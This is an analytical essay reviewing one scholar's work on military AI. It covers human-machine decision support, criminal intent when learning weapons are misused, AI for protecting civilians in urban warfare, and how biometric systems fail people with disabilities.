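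She also sees a use for AI in helping people manage their emotions. Researchers are working on non-invasive decision support systems that would make users more aware of what they feel and help them "take ownership" of it. This is more cautious than her 2023 abstract, in which AI would help to "nurture, shape, and channel particular emotions" of military decision-makers. But she argues that no technology is neutral, and that would include these systems. Someone has to decide which feelings they should calm, and an army could use them to reduce reluctance to kill as well as panic and rage. Her wording suggests that the user should be in charge, but she does not explain how to ensure this.

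In the interview she said that her account builds on "faith in human moral capacities". She called this ideal aspirational, and said that without it people may accept technology that erodes their ability to decide. This is a slightly surprising conclusion for a posthumanist argument that began by criticising an idealised human. She could reply that she wants to rethink the human rather than erase it, and that people can act morally without being perfectly rational. Even so, soldiers do commit crimes, so this faith cannot replace outside checks on their conduct.

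### Use by commanders, courts and reviewers

A military lawyer might ask what a commander should now do differently. This question and the next two do not come from published critics. Greipl's new account of the human does not add a rule to Article 57. Her texts offer practical advice, such as leaving morally loaded decisions to people and training users to question outputs. But one can accept this advice without posthumanist theory, and the 2024 report bases much of the same advice on an attacker's ordinary duties.

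A court would have more trouble applying her account, because it has to decide whether a particular person or state breached a duty, and a relationship spread over a system's whole life may leave it with hundreds of people who each contributed a little. Her account could help a judge decide what a reasonable commander should have known about a system's limits. For the earlier stages, other lawyers have found a stronger basis in existing law. Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák (2026), in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, summarise two such proposals, both of which turn an idea close to hers into duties that a state can carry out. Marco Roscini applies the duty to "respect and ensure respect" for IHL, found in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, to the design, testing and purchase of military AI. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja want legal reviews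 to continue throughout a system's operational life.

Greipl suggests that AI need not meet a human standard, which an arms manufacturer could welcome, but she does not propose dropping the legal rules. A lawyer might ask how anyone can approve a system without a human benchmark. The question she proposes instead implies a different test, which is how well people comply with the legal rules when they use the system.

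A made-up example shows why this may be a better test. Suppose an officer working alone mistakes 8 of 100 civilian buildings for military ones, software mistakes 5, and their errors are independent. If the army attacks only when both classify a building as military, it will wrongly attack 0.4 in 100 civilian buildings, though it will also miss more real targets. If the officer always follows the software, the figure is 5. If the army attacks when either classifies a building as military, the figure is 12.6. The software makes fewer of these mistakes than the officer in all three cases, but a reviewer cannot tell from that alone whether using it would protect civilians.

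It is still unclear how officers would behave in practice. Shany and Shereshevsky describe experiments with mixed results. In one, members of the public trusted highly trained people more than highly trained AI, but trusted less-trained AI more than less-trained people. In another, national security experts were less likely to start military action when AI had done the intelligence analysis than when human analysts had. A reviewer therefore needs to test a system with the people who will use it.

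*Designing Lawful Military AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, discusses two Israeli systems: Lavender, which flags suspected Hamas operatives, and Gospel, which suggests objects to attack. It argues that both could in principle pass a formal weapons review, because the main difficulty is how the armed forces use them. Greipl's test would cover that use, but to know how people "best" uphold the law with AI, a reviewer must also know how well they uphold it without AI.

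The thesis is largely compatible with her ICRC post with Zhou, whose full title says that AI should support humans and not replace them. That wording seems to put a human at the centre and a tool at the side, which is the picture she criticises, but her 2025 post also says that AI should assist people "rather than displace" them. "Support" can therefore be read as the aim, and mutual influence as what happens even when armies pursue it.

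With Zhou, she asked for safeguards that give users adequate time and a second source of data. But in 2025 she wrote that time limits and other restrictions that make people engage critically with the output may help but are "unlikely to be sufficient", because assumptions enter a system long before anyone reads its output. The safeguards in the ICRC post can still serve as a minimum, but her own theory requires more.

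### Two other defences of the human role

Joanna Wilson, a law lecturer at the University of the West of Scotland, also defends emotions. In the ICRC's *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), she argues that they are essential to moral reasoning and that empathy and caution restrain violence. She also argues that whoever takes a life should be able to know and express their reasons. She acknowledges that emotions contribute to revenge killings, but answers that AI is arguably no more predictable than people. Whether that is true depends on the system and the task, and it is probably wrong for some narrow tasks.

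Wilson and Greipl agree about emotions but disagree about technology. Wilson wants AI to remain strictly a tool for human ends, under meaningful human control at all times. Greipl doubts that anything that shapes its user's decisions can be only a tool. Wilson's position is easier to turn into an instruction, but Greipl's better explains why an officer who formally obeys that instruction may still be following the machine.

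Shany and Shereshevsky defend the human role without relying on emotions. They assume that autonomous weapons may one day obey IHL as well as soldiers or better, but they still see a reason to object. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so a soldier can always choose not to fire. Their best-known example, which they take from the philosopher Michael Walzer, is George Orwell's account of an enemy in the Spanish Civil War who ran past half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not feel like it. An autonomous weapon would attack every lawful target it was programmed to attack, so the person targeted could not hope to be spared in this way.

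They allow that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh this loss of choice, and that engineers might one day build weapons that imitate restraint, which would weaken the argument. They also say that the argument does not apply directly to decision support, because an officer who defers to a system's assessment of whether a target is lawful can still decide to spare it. They treat the formal ability to refuse as decisive, however strong the pressure. The law likewise holds soldiers criminally responsible for what they do under pressure from their comrades.

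Greipl's work gives a reason to doubt that the formal ability to refuse is enough. Orwell spared the man because he saw the trousers. An officer whose screen shows only a location and the words "enemy combatant, 96 per cent" is just as free to refuse, but does not know the one fact that might have led them to do so.

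## Her articles on cities, war crimes and biometrics

### Protecting civilians in cities

Greipl argues that governments have invested in AI for faster and more precise targeting and neglected AI that could show an officer the civilians near an enemy as well as the enemy's location. She made this argument in the Military Law and the Law of War Review in December 2023, returning to a subject she had worked on at the ICRC. The Lieber Institute published a shorter version, *Artificial Intelligence for Better Protection of Civilians During Urban Warfare*, in March 2024.

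Her subject is civilian harm mitigation, the measures taken before, during and after operations to prevent or reduce harm to civilians. These go beyond judging whether an attack is lawful. A lawful strike on an electrical substation may still leave a district without water, and an army can reduce that harm if it knows in advance which pumps depend on the substation. The US Department of Defense and the EU's military staff have adopted policies on such measures. Greipl suggests uses for AI at each stage of an operation, from training to the aftermath.

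Before deploying, troops could train in virtual cities that reproduce the many levels of a real city and the people who live there. AI could simulate the enemy, so that commanders learn to respond to tactics that endanger civilians. Planners could use software to map hospitals, power plants and water sources, and show how they depend on one another. She cites Ukraine, where attacks on power plants have cut electricity, heat and hot water in many cities. Such a map would help an army avoid the worst damage and decide where to send help.

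During the operation, AI could analyse civilians' "patterns of life", meaning when and where people usually move within, into and out of a district. Soldiers may soon have systems that let them see through walls, which Greipl expects to reduce mistaken attacks on civilians indoors. Object recognition could warn of fleeing civilians, spot protected symbols, or signal that the estimate of civilian harm has changed. After an attack, software could compare casualty data with the troops' tactics to find out which protective measures worked and why. Once the fighting ends, it could detect landmines in thermal images.

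Greipl gives very little evidence that any of this works. Her post contains no test results, and she mostly writes that AI "could" or "may soon" do these things. She once states as fact that AI can analyse patterns of life "more effectively than human data analysts", but she cites no comparison. For object recognition, she relies on a report about AI's potential by the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organization. The post also gives no figures for what governments spend on targeting and on protection, so the claim of neglect is plausible but unmeasured.

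Some of her proposals are much easier to check than others. An engineer can test mine-detection software by burying a hundred dummy mines in a field and counting how many it finds. Nobody can rerun a battle to see which measure spared lives, so analysis after an attack would often yield only correlations. Detecting a man through a wall does not establish whether he is a fighter. An army seeking to pressure civilians could use the infrastructure map to find the substation that most hospitals depend on. Greipl acknowledges in general terms that some of her proposals carry risks, but says her focus is on the opportunities.

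A later post on the ICRC's blog, Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms*, argues that AI leaves the rules on attacks unchanged but affects what commanders can foresee, compare and justify in advance. This matters for proportionality, since a commander who sees on a map that a substation feeds a hospital has to count the harm to the hospital. If the data omit a clinic, however, the commander may overlook the harm to it and later use the map as an excuse. Geairon concludes that protection depends less on how well the technology performs than on the legal discipline, transparency and human judgement with which armies use it. That is a good reason to doubt that the investment Greipl calls for would be enough.

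### War crimes committed on purpose

In *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, Greipl (2023) examines people who use AI systems to commit crimes intentionally. At the time, lawyers writing about AI and war crimes were mostly asking who is responsible when a weapon malfunctions or does something unexpected. The article appeared in a special issue of the Journal of International Criminal Justice, alongside others on honest mistakes in targeting, unintended attacks and failures to stop an attack. In their *Introduction*, the issue's editors, Gaeta and Bo, single out her focus on intentional use as new.

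She opens with the Chinese government's reported use of AI and surveillance cameras to track Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The UN human rights office said in 2022 that China's treatment of them may amount to crimes against humanity. The example makes the subject seem urgent, but it falls outside her analysis, which covers only crimes that a person commits directly with an AI system and leaves out surveillance that helps others commit them.

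A conviction requires proof of a material element (the prohibited act and its results) and a mental element (the accused's state of mind). Greipl assumes the material element is proven and examines the mental one. Her example is killing or wounding a person who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight, for instance because of injury), a crime that requires a particular result. Crimes defined by conduct alone, such as enlisting children under 15, raise fewer problems because the prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused foresaw a result.

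In her example, a soldier (A) wants an enemy soldier (B) dead, although B is already wounded and can no longer fight. To kill him, A uses a weapon that relies on data-driven learning, and B dies. A wanted this death, but Article 30 of the Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) requires both "intent" and "knowledge". A person intends a result if they mean to cause it, or if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Statute defines knowledge of a result in the same words as this second form of intent. Under the court's leading interpretation since 2009, those words require virtual certainty.

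Most scholars think that meaning to kill is enough, even if the killer considers success unlikely. On this reading, A is guilty. A minority thinks the prosecutor must also prove knowledge, meaning that A was virtually certain the weapon would kill B. A learning system can behave in ways that even its programmers could not predict, especially on a battlefield, where conditions keep changing. On the minority view, if A knew that the weapon was erratic, he can argue that he hoped B would die but could not have known that B would.

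Opacity is less of an obstacle than unpredictability. Greipl points out that the accused need only foresee the essential course of events, much as people know that a kettle boils water without knowing exactly how. A soldier who has often used a weapon may know very well what it will do without understanding its AI model. But she thinks soldiers can form reliable expectations only when the task is extremely narrow and the battlefield unusually simple, as when a weapon fires at tanks for a strictly limited time where no civilians could be present.

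The stricter reading has strange results even without AI. Suppose A fires a rifle at B from so far away that he expects to miss nine times in ten, but he hits and kills B. He was not virtually certain that he would kill B, so he too would escape conviction. This comparison, which is not Greipl's, suggests that the stricter reading is itself flawed and that judges could close the gap just by adopting the majority's view.

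Greipl considers a broader remedy called *dolus eventualis*, which requires only that the accused foresaw a risk of the crime and accepted it. ICC judges allowed this in 2007 but have since rejected it. Adopting it would make it harder for perpetrators to escape liability by blaming an unpredictable weapon, and would push armies to set clear standards for using one. But it would also make it easier to convict every defendant at the court, including those whose crimes involve no software.

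Greipl then changes the example so that A aims at B but the weapon kills C, another wounded soldier. On the majority view, A is guilty of attempting to kill B. A neither wanted C's death nor knew that it would happen, so a prosecutor could at best prove negligence, which Article 30 does not cover. English and Italian law would transfer A's intent from B to C, because A wanted to kill a human being and did so. The prevailing view in Germany is that A is guilty of attempting to kill B and of negligently killing C. Greipl thinks this approach fits the ICC's strict rules better, but because the ICC could not punish A's negligence, nobody would be held responsible for C's death.

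The outcome also depends on who made the mistake. If A had pointed the weapon at C believing he was B, A would have mistaken the victim's identity, and national courts would generally convict A of intentional killing. If A instead gave the weapon a photograph of B to find and it picked out C, A would have aimed at the right person but the software would have misidentified the victim. Greipl does not discuss this variant, though she warns against drawing too close a parallel with an ordinary missed shot.

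She concludes that deliberate misuse can leave gaps in criminal responsibility, and that closing them involves a difficult choice. Courts could protect victims from perpetrators who exploit unpredictable systems, or keep to the principle of punishing only what the law clearly made a crime. She presents the article as a starting point and does not choose between the two.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, are more willing to let judges adapt the law. They write mainly about decision support and people who rely on it too readily, using Israel's reported use of Lavender and Gospel as their case study. They propose that courts treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate". Commanders can be liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about and failed to prevent, so this would replace virtual certainty with a negligence standard.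 The duty to train troops would become a duty to design, test and update the system properly. Developers, procurement officers and operators could also count as commanders. They also propose the "digital co-perpetrator", which would cover people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely.

In Greipl's example, treating the weapon as a subordinate could make A responsible for C's death if A should have known that it might attack someone other than B. This approach fits B's death poorly, because the court would be convicting A of failing to control a weapon that did exactly what he wanted.

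The idea also has a legal weakness. Scharf and Bazzy themselves cite Guido Acquaviva's point that the Statute's rule on superiors is written for human beings. Software has no guilty mind, so it is unclear what crime the commander failed to prevent a subordinate from committing. The ICC must also interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, which is why Greipl is cautious about transferring intent. Scharf and Bazzy say the law needs no entirely new rules, but their proposal is more convincing as an argument for amending the Statute than as an interpretation of it.

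### Biometrics and the "normal" body

Biometrics is the automated recognition of individuals from biological or behavioural characteristics, such as the face, iris, voice or gait. A sensor records a person, and software extracts measurable features, compares them with stored records and reports a match if they are similar enough. According to *Legal Issues Arising From the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics* (Zwanenburg, 2026), the United States and its partners used biometrics widely in Iraq and Afghanistan.

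Greipl's 2025 article in the Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies is about how biometric systems affect people with disabilities. According to the editors' summary in *Introduction to Symposium on the Law Applicable to the Use of Biometrics* (Zwanenburg, Kajander and colleagues, 2025), she criticises the assumptions that human bodies are all similar and that each has unique features that never change. War undermines the second assumption because people lose limbs or suffer burns.

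In an October 2025 post for the Lieber Institute, *The Body Does Not Lie, or Does It?*, she gives examples of how biometric systems can fail people with atypical bodies or speech. Hand scanners are set up for palms of a certain size, cameras for people of typical height, and voice recognition for unimpeded speech. Developers also train the algorithms on data that include few atypical bodies. As a result, the system may fail to register people with a prosthetic limb or a facial deformity, or may match them only with low confidence. People it cannot register may miss out on aid or early warnings.

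The opposite error is seeing a threat where there is none. In Greipl's example, a soldier scans an autistic civilian, and the ambiguous reading of the person's behaviour leads the troops to suspect an enemy. This goes beyond biometrics in the strict sense, because the system has to judge what someone might do as well as who they are. But developers can turn one kind of tool into the other. *Bodily harms* (2023), a report by the digital rights group Access Now, warns that a clinical tool for tracking attention and "nervousness" can be repurposed for "AI lie detectors" used by police and armed forces. Such a tool could easily mistake an autistic person's avoidance of eye contact for nervousness. The report also covers gait analysis, according to Scoop's *No Such Thing As A "Normal" Body*.

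An invented example shows how a gait system could do this. Suppose software at a checkpoint has learned how people usually walk and flags anyone whose stride is very different, in case they are hiding a weapon. Of 10,000 civilians who pass, 300 have an impairment that affects their walk. If the software flags 40 per cent of these 300 and 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 120 people with an impairment and 97 without. People with an impairment make up 3 per cent of the crowd but 55 per cent of those flagged, and an overall accuracy of almost 98 per cent would again hide this disparity.

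The presumption of civilian status should protect the autistic civilian when a reading is ambiguous, but Greipl worries that soldiers who know little about disability will treat the ambiguity as a sign of danger. Breitegger similarly argues in *Increasing visibility of persons with disabilities in armed conflict* that the existing rules protect people with disabilities, but those who apply them must take more account of the particular risks these people face. In a companion post for the Lieber Institute, Emelie Andersin notes that a correct facial recognition match can establish who someone is, but not whether the law protects them from attack.

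Greipl wants developers to design biometric systems together with people with disabilities, and to record disability, gender and age in their datasets. She says a system should be able to switch to another identifier, such as voice or gait, when one is unreliable. It should also alert a human when it treats a disabled person's data as an outlier, before anyone acts on the result. She says better engineering is not enough, as she does when criticising technical fixes for bias. She also wants armies to run drills with low-confidence readings, recognise people with disabilities as a protected group in their doctrine, and set aside money for adapted equipment.

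These remedies would probably help, but some have drawbacks. Switching to gait recognition helps someone with a facial injury, but is much less useful to someone with cerebral palsy, which can affect speech and movement. Better datasets require information about disabilities, and in a war zone a hostile force could misuse a list of vulnerable people. Greipl also suggests that armies use biometrics to identify people with special needs in real time so they can tailor warnings, set up safe corridors and send rescuers, which would require the same sensitive information. She acknowledges the risks to privacy and safety, but does not say who should hold the data.

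Zwanenburg is more optimistic about the technology. He writes that AI can make biometric systems much more accurate and reduce errors across demographic groups, although it also worsens the legal problems biometrics already raised. But he told a conference in Tallinn in October 2025 that accuracy is often lower in practice than advertised (Kajander, Zwanenburg and Myshina, 2026, *Report on the Conference on the Law Applicable*). At the same conference, Greipl and Jonathan Andrew spoke about the influence of private companies on military biometrics.

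### Civilian behaviour as a source of error

The pattern-of-life analysis that Greipl recommended in 2024 also relies on an idea of normal behaviour, so it could produce the errors she described in 2025. If the software uses phone signals and camera footage to estimate how many people are in a building, it may miss a woman who uses a wheelchair, has no mobile phone and rarely leaves her fourth-floor flat. A commander would then expect fewer civilian deaths than a strike would cause. The software may also mark a man's routine as suspicious because he goes out only at night to avoid crowds that distress him.

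Greipl recommended the analysis as a way to protect civilians, not to select targets, but armies can use the same kind of data for both. Scharf and Bazzy recount that Lavender reportedly scores people partly on how often they change their phone or address. Families fleeing from bombs also change address often, so the movements that should alert an army to civilians in danger could make those civilians look more like fighters.

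Neither of her posts addresses this tension. The 2024 post has only its general caveat about risks, and the 2025 post does not mention pattern-of-life analysis. Her later remedies would still help. More representative data could improve the software's estimates of how many people stay at home, and human review of outliers might clear the man who goes out at night. But even with better data, a system designed to find unusual behaviour will still single out people whose behaviour really is unusual.

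An army could reduce the danger by limiting which decisions the output can justify, though Greipl does not propose this. It would treat signs of civilians in a building as a reason to delay or cancel a strike, but would never approve a strike solely because there were no such signs, or target anyone because of an unusual routine. Someone would still have to check the building by other means to protect the woman on the fourth floor.
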